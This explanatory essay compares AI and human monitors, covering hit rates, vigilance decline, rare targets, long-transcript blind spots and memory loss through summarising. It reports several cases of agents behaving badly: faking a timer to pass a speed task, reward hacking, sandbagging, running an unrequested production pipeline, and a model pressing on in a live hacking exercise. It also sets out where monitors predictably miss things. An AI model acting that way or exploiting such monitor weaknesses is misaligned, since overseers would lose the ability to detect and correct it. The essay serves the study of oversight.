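# How AI monitors and human monitors differ in memory, scale and shared blind spots

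## What counts as a monitor, and how is a monitor judged?

A monitor watches people or machines and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Sentries, lifeguards and radar operators are monitors. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have recently become monitors too.

A familiar example of a monitor is a guard watching a bank of screens. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013), in *Looking for trouble*, fitted eye trackers to two trained operators in a Scottish police control room, where about 100 street cameras fed a wall of 47 screens. Each operator also had a desk screen that could show any one camera. Both spent more than 90% of their time on the desk screen, and one never looked at the wall in two of the three sessions. They chose what to watch based on what they expected to happen, checking nightclubs closely at night and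 hardly ever in mid-morning. Six 15-minute recordings are weak evidence about guards in general, but other guards also have to choose what to watch, since an earlier survey of 11 control rooms found between 27 and 520 cameras per operator.

The newer case is a language model that monitors a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. Each of the agent's sessions produces a transcript, which is a full record of its messages, its tool calls (commands to other software) and their results. The monitoring model takes the transcript as input and outputs a score. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, AI companies already run such models on the work of their internal agents, and human reviewers examine whatever the models flag.

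People who compare AI and human monitors tend to make four claims about AI monitors: they attend to everything they are given, they remember what they have read, they do not tire, and they fail together because many of them are copies of one model. The first three are advantages, but the fourth could cancel much of their benefit, because if every copy overlooks the same trick, a thousand copies catch it no more often than one does.

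### From transcript to alert

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads records of behaviour and scores or flags them. If it is a language model, it is given written instructions that define which behaviour is bad and how bad it is. *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, starts from instructions of about 281 lines in 15 components, including a definition, an example and a structure for the model's reasoning.

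Software then gives the model the instructions and the transcript together. A long transcript may be sent in pieces. *MALT* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, describes a monitor that receives each transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk so that the model can still see the task. The model replies with a score from 0 to 10 and a reason for it. A person chooses the threshold for an alert. If the threshold is 7, a score of 7 or more triggers an alert and a lower score does not.

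Some monitors answer only "safe" or "dangerous" instead of giving a score. They still have a threshold, but whoever writes the monitor's instructions sets it for every user. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives this as one reason to prefer scores, which let each user decide how much risk to tolerate.

A case from the same work shows how much that last step matters. An agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, changing live data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave it a 2, on the grounds that the fix was correct and nothing had broken. Claude Opus 4.8 gave it a 5 and GPT-5.5 a 7. With the threshold at 7, only GPT-5.5 of the three raises an alert. So even an AI monitor that reads every line and identifies a violation can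 fail to raise an alert.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a monitor scores 100 transcripts, of which 10 are truly bad (the numbers are invented).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 8 hits | 2 misses | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 false alarms | 81 correct passes | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. A miss is a bad case that the monitor does not flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all watched cases that are bad, here 10 of 100, which is also 10% by coincidence.

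A false-alarm rate of 10% means that the monitor flags 10% of harmless transcripts. The share of alerts that are false can be much higher. In the table it is more than half, 9 out of 17, because harmless transcripts far outnumber bad ones. This share rises as bad cases become rarer.

Machine-learning papers also call the hit rate "recall". A course page from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, lists recall, sensitivity and true positive rate as names for the same fraction, hits divided by hits plus misses. Recall in this sense has nothing to do with remembering. A monitor could flag 95 of every 100 bad transcripts and remember none of them an hour later. Using "hit rate" for the fraction and "memory" for what a monitor retains avoids confusion.

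With a threshold of 7, the invented monitor has 8 hits and 9 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 4 might give 9 hits and 27 false alarms, while raising it to 9 might give 5 hits and 2 false alarms. The model and the score it gives each transcript are the same in all three cases. At the bottom of the scale, the monitor flags everything, so its 100% hit rate is worthless. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter, where a higher threshold files fewer legitimate emails as spam but lets more spam into the inbox.

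A hit rate quoted alone therefore tells a reader almost nothing. The same goes for people. Psychologists call a person's threshold the criterion, and it shifts with what hits and false alarms cost: a guard whose last three call-outs were for nothing may well wait for stronger evidence before making a fourth. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain the standard way of separating the criterion from skill, signal detection theory. It puts the evidence in each case on one scale. Harmless cases form a hump towards the low end, bad cases form a hump further up, and the humps overlap. Skill is the distance between the two peaks, written d′ ("d-prime"), and the criterion is the point on the scale above which the watcher says "yes". If both humps are bell curves of equal width, then

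d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve.

Monitor A has the rates in the table, 80% hits and 10% false alarms, which gives d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Monitor B catches only 60% of bad cases but has false alarms on 2% of harmless ones, so d′ = 0.25 + 2.05 = 2.30. B is slightly better at telling bad cases from harmless ones, even though it catches fewer bad cases. If its threshold were loosened until it also had false alarms on 10% of harmless cases, it should catch about 85% of bad ones.

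That calculation assumes that scores follow bell curves, and real scores may not. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between the extremes of 0 and 10, so moving the threshold changed few verdicts. It is safer to fix a false-alarm rate and measure the hit rate at that rate. METR chose 5%, roughly what its staff could check by hand during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking (exploiting a task in a way its designers did not intend) and 78% of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

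Studies of human guards often report detection rates without false-alarm rates. In an experiment with prison cameras that Stainer and colleagues cite, people detected 83% of suspicious events when they watched 4 screens, 84% with 9 screens and 64% with 16. The drop at 16 screens could mean that there were too many to follow, but it could also mean that people had become more cautious about reporting events. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that false alarms can distinguish the two explanations, because they rise when skill falls and drop when caution grows. This doesn't work if people raised hardly any false alarms to begin with.

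A hit rate also needs a denominator, and this is probably the weakest part of the whole business. To know what share of bad cases a monitor flags, somebody has to know about the bad cases that it did not flag. Researchers mostly solve this by making the bad cases themselves. METR told a model to sandbag and collected the results; it warns that these examples are often obvious and that its hit rates may be too high for a model that hides well. Apollo Research inserted failures into real coding sessions and had a chain of other models settle how severe each was, so a monitor scores well there by agreeing with other models. (When people checked 100 of those reference scores by hand, they agreed with 99.)

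The companies' own figures have the same problem. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI notes that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone sees it, and the company does not report how many reach a person.

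### Weights, copies and families

A language model's weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, determine its behaviour and hold everything it knows from training. Ordinary use doesn't change them. The model has to receive any other information as text in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives the limit for its current flagship models as a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

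A monitor's memory is what it retains and can use later. An AI monitor can in principle use all of a transcript while it is in the context window. A new session starts with an empty window, so the monitor has nothing from the old transcript unless software has saved notes and feeds them back in.

A copy is another running instance of a model with the same weights. A company that wants a thousand transcripts read at once can start a thousand copies, which differ only in the text they receive and in the randomness in how they generate replies. Human training does not produce copies. In the Scottish control room, the senior operator had personally trained the junior one, yet the junior operator moved on from each scene about 35 seconds sooner.

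A model family is a looser grouping of models from one developer that share training methods, data or a base model (the starting point from which the developer trains several products). Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 belong to one family but have different weights. When Apollo Research had both score the same transcripts, their rankings still agreed more closely with each other than either did with the reference scores.

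### Lapses and blind spots

Two monitors can have the same hit rate but fail in different ways. A lapse is a miss by chance, so the same monitor might well catch the case if given it again. A blind spot is a kind of case that a monitor misses systematically.

Two monitors that each catch 80 of 100 bad transcripts may miss the other 20 for different reasons, and a single pass cannot show the difference. If the misses are pure lapses, a second reading should catch about 16 of the 20, but if they come from a blind spot, the monitor will still miss all 20 on the tenth reading.

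Apollo Research had models score the same transcripts repeatedly and averaged the results. This brought most models hardly any closer to the reference scores, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. The smallest models improved most. The largest models' scores varied less between runs and improved little with averaging, which suggests that a good part of their remaining error is repeated in every run.

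It can be hard to tell from a single miss whether a monitor had a lapse or has a blind spot, as an example from METR shows. An agent was asked to make a piece of code run faster. Instead, it replaced the computer's clock function with one that reported a thousandth of the true time, and it left a comment in the code describing the trick. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. This may have been a lapse. To find out, one would run the monitor on the same transcript twenty times and, if it missed the trick every time, test it on other tricks with clocks. Only a pattern of misses across such cases would count as a blind spot.

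People also have both kinds of failure. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, a study of people monitoring security cameras, treats sustained attention and inattentional blindness as separate factors. Poor sustained attention produces lapses. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. It is closer to a blind spot, since it tends to hide one kind of event, the kind the guard was not looking for.

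The usual remedy for a blind spot is to add a second monitor that does not have it. An ensemble combines several monitors' verdicts on the same case. How much it helps depends on error correlation, which is how much more often its members err on the same cases than they would by chance.

Which blind spots matter depends on what the monitor watches. It may watch people, such as crowds on a street camera or a company's staff, who will mostly know little about the model that reads their records. It may watch another AI system, possibly one from its own model family that has similar habits of judgement and can perhaps predict what the monitor will let pass. Or it may check its own work, using the same weights that produced any mistakes to look for them.

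## Do AI monitors avoid the lapses of attention that people have?

An AI monitor does not tire as it reads more transcripts, because each one can go to a fresh session of the same model. It can still lose accuracy within one long transcript, and a narrow instruction can make it pass over things it would otherwise report. Both weaknesses look much like human ones, though the causes are probably different.

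### The decline over a watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why air force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radar. He devised a deliberately dull test, which he published in 1948. A pointer moved round a dial in small jumps, about one a second, and the observer had to report the rare double jumps, which came at irregular intervals. Air force observers did this for two hours at a stretch. Their performance dropped by roughly 10 to 15% after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended that nobody keep such a watch for longer than 30 minutes.

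Psychologists call this fall in the hit rate with time on task the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove it by interrupting the watch with a telephone call or a half-hour break. Telling observers how well they were doing also worked, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

The decline is less clearly a problem for people in real jobs. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 publications on the subject but only four studies of people at work. Two, on radar operators, had conflicting results. In a third, airport screeners who worked for up to an hour caught as many simulated threats as screeners who stopped after 20 minutes. The fourth, on Norwegian breast screening, found a small drop in detected cancers,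 about 5% over the first 100 cases.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from 1,069,566 women. The share of cancers the experts caught did not change over 200 consecutive cases, which for most of them meant more than two hours without a proper break. Their false alarms fell, and the share of women they recalled for further tests dropped from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th case. They also got faster, from 74 seconds a case to 55. Easier cases later in the session can't explain this, because in half of the trial two experts read each batch in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern.

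These experts chose their own pace and breaks, and a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished, whereas Mackworth's double jump was over in a moment. A guard watching live cameras is roughly like Mackworth's observers, while someone reading transcripts is closer to the mammogram readers. So the human reviewer whom an AI monitor might replace may decline much less than the laboratory work suggests.

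### Weaker perception, or more reluctance to report?

A falling hit rate can reflect a loss of skill (a lower d′) or a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Psychologists have argued over which it is since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of skill, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of skill.

The pace of the task may explain some of the disagreement. Parasuraman reviewed the literature in the late 1970s and found that watchers lost skill only when events came quickly and they had to compare each one with a remembered standard. He also found that watchers became less willing to report a signal in almost every task. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, however, found some loss of skill in the great majority of them, including slow and simple tasks.

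Some of that loss may be an artefact of counting. Suppose a watcher catches 90% of targets and raises a false alarm on only one harmless event in 300 (d′ = 4). In a session with 100 harmless events, she will usually raise none. Later her criterion becomes stricter, with no change in her skill, and her hit rate drops to 78%. Her true false-alarm rate drops too, but the count is already zero and can't fall further. An experimenter who calculates d′ from the counts sees fewer hits and unchanged false alarms, and wrongly concludes that she has lost about half a unit of skill.

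Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Thomson and colleagues that avoided this problem. People watched a stream of words and responded to any four-legged creature. For one group, the stream included lures, which were creatures without four legs, and these drew enough false alarms to count. When the experimenters compared only the responses to targets and lures, they still found the stricter criterion but no longer found a loss of skill.

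Lapses of attention can also look like weaker perception. A guard with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has a d′ (a measure of how well he distinguishes signals from noise) of 2.12. If he daydreams for a fifth of his watch and reports nothing during that time, his hit rate drops to 64%, his false-alarm rate drops to 8%, and his measured d′ falls to 1.76. He appears to perceive less well and to have become more cautious, although neither is true while he is paying attention.

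The most consistent change in human monitors is a growing reluctance to report. They also sometimes stop looking, and in fast, demanding tasks they may see less well. Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far to say that people never lose skill. The mammogram readers showed the more common pattern of growing reluctance, since their criterion became stricter while their d′ held steady.

### Rare targets

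People miss more targets not only after a long time on watch but also when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images that resembled baggage x-rays, and varied how often a target was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that study missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did.

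Most things worth monitoring for are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports this effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers as well as students in a laboratory.

One explanation is that people who seldom find anything search each image for less time and demand stronger evidence before they report a target. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes misses to this demand for stronger evidence, not to early quitting. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people and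 attributed the misses to wandering thoughts. More than one of these explanations could be true. Most of them, though, depend on the watcher learning from experience that there is usually nothing to find, and a model that starts afresh with every transcript has no such experience.

### Seeing without reporting

People can also look straight at something and not report it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) had radiologists search five sets of CT images for lung nodules, and put an image of a gorilla the size of a matchbook into one of the scans. Eighty-three percent of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, and many of those had looked directly at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* calls this perhaps the best-known study of its kind in radiology.

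Expertise can make this worse. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in fingerprints and found that professional analysts missed a large one more often than novices did. Robson and Tangen take this as a sign of skill, since experts filter out what is irrelevant to the comparison. But experts can also miss findings that matter. In one medical case, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

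Language models can also fail to report a danger when their task focuses on something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four models on 64 short radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated, dangerous finding such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report the nodule and nothing else, no model mentioned the dangerous finding.

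In the last of these results, the models were only obeying the instruction. The work-up result is harder to explain that way, because nothing in that instruction told the models to leave anything out. Shin replies to the objection that the models were just following instructions by saying that the people in gorilla experiments were too. That seems fair, but Shin measures only what a model writes, so the experiment can't show whether a model failed to register the collapsed lung or registered it and left it out as off topic. The evidence is also limited because it comes from a single-author preprint, templates generated the scenarios, and two language models judged the answers. The gap ranged from almost nothing to complete across seven models, and one flagship model kept reporting dangerous findings whatever the instruction.

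The risk for an AI monitor is that its instructions define bad behaviour too narrowly. A monitor whose instructions ask only about stolen passwords may well pass over an agent that deletes a customer's records. Because this is a blind spot rather than a lapse, running the monitor again with the same instructions would probably not help, but asking a different question might. In a trial with 24 scenarios, Shin had a separate model check each answer with an open-ended instruction, and this check restored every finding that the narrow instruction had suppressed.

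### Why a model does not tire between transcripts

The vigilance decrement happens because something in the watcher changes over the hours. An AI monitor that scores each transcript in a new session treats the ten-thousandth transcript of the night the same way as the first, because its weights stay the same and its context window starts empty each time. If it scores the same transcript differently at nine in the evening and at five in the morning, the difference comes from randomness in how the model generates text.

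The threshold for an alert stays put too. It is a number in a piece of software, and it does not creep from 7 to 8 because the last three alerts came to nothing. The best-established part of the human decline, the stricter criterion, therefore has no way in unless a person changes the setting. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, makes a related point, that human vigilance depends on attention and physiology and has no obvious counterpart in a program that keeps nothing from one call to the next. (Physiology seems to matter among animals as well. Rats and jumping spiders decline over a watch, whereas dolphins, which can sleep with half of the brain at a time, have detected tones for 120 hours on end.)

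This advantage depends on the monitor starting afresh. If software keeps one session open for as long as an agent works, everything the agent does piles up in the context window, so a longer watch means more text for the monitor to handle. Some researchers call what happens then fatigue. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses the term for models that drift during a long output, and measures it partly by how far the model's attention to its original instructions decays, where attention is the weight the network gives to each earlier piece of text. The models were small, with up to 13 billion parameters. Unlike a tired person, a model recovers completely as soon as the software opens a new session.

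Long outputs matter when someone asks a monitor to judge many items in one reply. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had models repeat a single simple operation many times over, for example replacing letters in a string according to a rule. If each step failed independently with probability e, the chance of a perfect run of N steps would be

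(1 − e)^N.

With e at 0.1%, that gives about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The models did worse than this. Errors built up faster than the number of steps grew, until accuracy dropped sharply, and Hou and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that errors were independent for every model and task they tried. A monitor that scores 500 messages one after another in a single reply is doing something similar. Scoring them in separate sessions would avoid this buildup of errors.

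### Accuracy in long transcripts

A more common case is a monitor that reads a great deal and writes only a score. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested how input length affects 18 models. Chroma sells software for finding relevant passages in large collections of text, so it has an interest in showing that models cope badly with long inputs. But its method is simple enough to judge on its merits. The testers hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long text and asked a question that the sentence answers. They varied only the amount of text around the needle.

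Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning, as measured by computer, to the sentence that answered it. Accuracy also fell when the testers added distractors, which were sentences on the same subject that did not answer the question. A monitor faces both conditions. For example, its instructions might say "destroys data without permission", while the transcript contains a terse command that only loosely resembles that phrase, among dozens of harmless commands that delete temporary files.

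Martin and Roger (May 2026) measured the effect on monitoring. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors, with instructions tuned to keep false alarms under 2%. The monitors missed bad actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, which is most of a million-token context window. The monitors did worst on bad actions in the middle of a transcript.

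The largest increases in the range of 2 to 30 times must come from monitors that missed few bad actions in short transcripts, because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. A rate can rise thirtyfold only if it starts at 3.3% or below, and a monitor that already misses 40% of bad actions in short transcripts can get at most two and a half times worse. A monitor with a small increase may therefore still miss more bad actions than the others at every transcript length.

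As with human watchers, more misses could mean that the models are worse at telling bad actions from harmless ones in a long text, or that they give lower scores to everything in it. Lower scores would also reduce false alarms, but these are already under 2%, so a drop would be hard to detect, and the miss rate alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Lowering the threshold for long transcripts would recover most of the lost hits if scores merely drift down, but would mainly add false alarms if the models discriminate less well.

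Chroma, by contrast, tried 11 positions for its needle and found no notable difference between them. The results may differ because a question about a particular fact specifies what to search for, whereas a monitor has to notice an action that nobody has described in advance. The models are also most of a year apart.

More recent work suggests that the size of the problem depends heavily on the model. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and this could not be predicted from their short-session results. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) studies four open models on multi-step information searches rather than monitoring. As their context grew, the models gave up or offered uncertain answers too early, somewhat like people who stop searching an image too soon.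 Neither result shows how Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or other successors of the models in Martin and Roger's study would do on 800,000 tokens. They may do much better, but each model would need to be tested.

### Do models also miss more when targets are rare?

There is good reason to expect AI monitors to avoid these lapses, at least when each transcript gets its own session. People learn on the job how rare harmful transcripts are, which can make them less attentive. An AI monitor that has just scored 9,999 harmless transcripts has no memory of them when it receives the next one.

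There is little direct evidence on whether AI monitors avoid lapses of attention. Mao came closest to testing this, by having three small open models repeat the same tool call and making it fail at set rates, from one time in 5 to one in 10,000. When the models had to explain each failure straight after it happened, their explanations were longest when one call in 20 failed, averaging 28 words. At the three rarest rates they averaged between 17 and 19 words. But the length of an explanation doesn't show whether a model would have noticed the failure, and a model asked to explain a failure has already had it pointed out. The first round of the experiment also produced no failures at the three rarest rates, so Mao ran a second round with guaranteed failures. In that round, the models differed in whether they recognised the failure as unusual.

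The rarity of violations could still affect an AI monitor through its instructions, if it is told that violations almost never happen, or through its training. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes image classifiers trained on human labels. The classifiers missed significantly more targets when the labels came from people who had worked with a target prevalence of 20% instead of 50%. They picked up only part of the human bias. In one comparison, the human labels missed 28% of targets and the models trained on them missed 24%. The study did not test language models, but companies also use human judgements to train and tune those, and a reluctance to flag violations could be passed on in the same way.

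A long transcript may be a third route. A single bad action among 800,000 tokens of harmless work is far into the text and very rare relative to the rest, and adding harmless text changes both its position and its rarity. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the length fixed, varying the number of bad actions, and checking whether the monitor catches a larger share when there are more of them.

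### Remedies for people and for models

The traditional remedy for people is a shorter watch. Rules still reflect Mackworth's half-hour, with airport screeners taking breaks every 20 to 30 minutes and readers of cervical screening slides every 10 to 15. But the study of airport screeners who worked for up to an hour found no benefit from the shorter stint. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues would let mammogram readers work uninterrupted for as long as they choose, because after a break their false alarms rise partway back to the higher starting level. Short shifts probably make most sense where events are brief and the watcher can't set the pace.

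The equivalent for a model is a shorter segment. Software can cut a transcript into pieces and give each to a new session, as METR's monitor does. This addresses the cause, because no session has to read 800,000 tokens, but it also increases false alarms. If that transcript is cut into 16 pieces of 50,000 tokens, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless pieces, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless transcript is 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28%, assuming the errors are independent. To get back to 2% for the whole transcript, the monitor could flag only about one harmless piece in 800, and the stricter threshold would make it miss some of the violations that the cutting was meant to catch. The monitor would also miss any violation that shows only when two distant steps in different pieces are read together, unless software carries notes from one piece to the next.

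Martin and Roger tried gentler measures: reminders, more reasoning before the verdict, and more frequent checks. These recovered part of the lost accuracy but required extra computation. Reminders helped the models, whereas telling Mackworth's observers to pay attention did not improve their performance. A likely reason is that a person on watch still remembers the task, while a model gives less weight to its instructions as other text accumulates, and a reminder repeats them next to the material they apply to.

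Most remedies for the low-prevalence effect in people have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done was the only one that helped, and it also raised false alarms. Airport software does something similar by continually mixing pictures of simulated weapons into the stream of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also reports a benefit from planted targets.

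Planted targets help keep people attentive by changing what they expect to find. They can't have that effect on an AI monitor that keeps no memory of earlier transcripts, so they serve only to test it. These targets need to appear at various depths in transcripts as long as the real ones, because a monitor that catches every planted target in a ten-page transcript may miss the same target after a thousand pages.

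## Does an AI monitor remember everything it has seen?

A monitor that starts afresh with every transcript doesn't tire, but it also doesn't remember the previous one. The log stores everything that happened, while the model that reads it retains very little. People who say that AI monitors forget nothing are usually thinking of the log.

### The log, the context window and the weights

Suppose that on Monday a coding agent copies a customer list into a temporary folder, which agents do all the time. On Thursday, in a new session, it uploads that folder to an outside site under the name "backup", which is also common. A monitor reads both transcripts and flags neither, because it would suspect a theft only if it remembered Monday's transcript while reading Thursday's.

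The log still has a word-for-word record of Monday's copying, and will for as long as the company keeps the file. But that record can affect Thursday's verdict only if a person or a program looks it up.

The monitor had Monday's transcript in its context window only while scoring it. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) explains that a model has no built-in way to keep what it saw in a session after the session ends.

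The weights last as long as the model does, but reading a transcript doesn't change them, so they contain no record of Monday's copying. A developer could train a later model on old transcripts, but that model would probably learn general patterns and retain particular events only in part.

The knowledge in the weights also stops at a certain date. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that a misconfiguration left connected to the real internet. The model, Claude Mythos 5, decided that the real systems it reached were fake, partly because their calendars showed 2026. Anthropic later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing, so the date may have been more of an excuse than a reason. Still, a human monitor working that year would not have found the date odd.

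In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving made a related distinction in human memory. Episodic memory is memory of particular events at particular times, and semantic memory is general knowledge with no date attached. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, traces the practice of storing raw session records back to Tulving. In these terms, an AI monitor's weights are roughly a semantic memory, and its only episodic memory is what software puts into its context window.

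### Retrieval and summaries

Retrieval is one way to put an old event into the window. Software searches the log and copies matching passages into the model's input. On Thursday, it could search for the folder's name and place the record of Monday's copying next to the upload. The copied passages are exact, but the search can miss relevant ones. If the agent renamed the folder on Wednesday, a search for the new name might find nothing from Monday, and the monitor would have no sign that anything was missing.

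In July 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for every stored security test in which Claude might have had internet access. The agent missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. One of them contained a break-in that nobody had known about.

Summarising loses different information. When a session has nearly filled the model's context window, software has the model summarise the work so far, clears the window and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction, and according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the vast majority of popular agents do it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, displays a warning afterwards that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

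In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied what is lost when an agent's session is summarized. They had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no program that merely wraps or derives from the original. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. An agent can recover its progress by re-reading its own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, summaries lost instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The three-rule test covered only two programs, and a language model judged which rules were missing, so the exact rates could be off.

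A lost restriction can also change what the task appears to be. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a summary leaves out a user's restriction on an email task and describes the task as deleting promotional mail and spam.

Prohibitions are among the worst sentences for a monitor to lose. An instruction like "Don't touch the customer database" makes a later deletion from that database a violation. If the monitor works from a summary that omits the instruction, the deletion will look ordinary.

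A monitor could also keep notes from one transcript to the next, such as descriptions of its past false alarms. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of note-keeping on puzzles. GPT-5.4 could solve 19 of them without notes. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same 19. When it drew its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline. The model had grouped puzzles that did not belong together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. A monitor could similarly drop "on the test server" from the note "uploads by the backup script on the test server are harmless".

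Newer models had a milder form of the problem. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of puzzles without notes. When it managed its own notes, its score peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without notes to 58%, then fell to 48%. Showing the model stored raw records worked about as well as showing it the written lessons, or better. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, warns that repeated summarising leaves "a sanitized, generic version of history" and recommends also keeping the raw records. These tests used puzzles rather than transcripts, but a monitor's notes would be rewritten in the same way.

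### How people remember

People forget quickly. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when relearning them. After an hour he saved less than half of the original effort, and after a day about a third.

People also reconstruct their memories, and can add things that never happened. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked one group how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked another group the same question with the word "hit". A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. There was none in the film, but 32% of the "smashed" group remembered seeing some, compared with 14% of the "hit" group.

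Loftus, Miller and Burns followed this in 1978 by showing people slides of a car at a road sign. Some viewers then answered a question that mentioned the wrong sign. When later asked to pick the slide they had seen, 41% of them chose correctly, compared with 75% of viewers whose question had mentioned the right sign. Loftus thought that the false detail could replace the original memory, but McCloskey and Zaragoza argued in 1985 that many of these viewers had never noticed the sign or had forgotten it, and accepted the detail in the question.

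A guard who describes last month's incident may sincerely report something a colleague suggested afterwards, while a log doesn't change when people talk about it. A model's notes can drift as it rewrites them, much as a guard's memory does, but if somebody has kept the log, the model can write new notes from it.

An experienced guard also carries useful knowledge from one case to the next. After a few months she knows which door always sticks and which visitor had to leave last week. The operators in the Scottish control room chose which cameras to watch based on what they expected at that hour. A newly started model lacks this local knowledge unless someone writes it into the instructions, though its general knowledge may be much broader than the guard's.

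But people also learn from experience that there is usually nothing to find, which is one reason they miss rare targets. Notes could give an AI monitor the same expectation. If its notes list 300 false alarms from one team, it may well score that team's next transcript lower, and the notes alone aren't enough to tell whether the lower score is justified.

### Wrongs that appear only in comparison

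Some failures can't be detected from a single record. Suppose a company's assistant serves many customers from one system, and a customer asks for the delivery address on file. If a fault has mixed in another customer's data, the assistant gives the wrong address, but it looks like any other address. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xin Xu of Carnegie Mellon University works out how well a monitor can detect such a failure from one record.

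Xu measures monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of clean runs that they pass:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [hit rate + (1 − false-alarm rate)] = ½ + ½ × (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

Flipping a coin gives 50%, and so does flagging everything. A monitor that reads one record at a time in effect sorts all possible records into a group it flags and a group it passes. The largest difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate that any sorting can achieve is the total variation distance, or TV. It is 0 if clean and bad runs produce the same records equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both. Therefore

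balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + TV/2.

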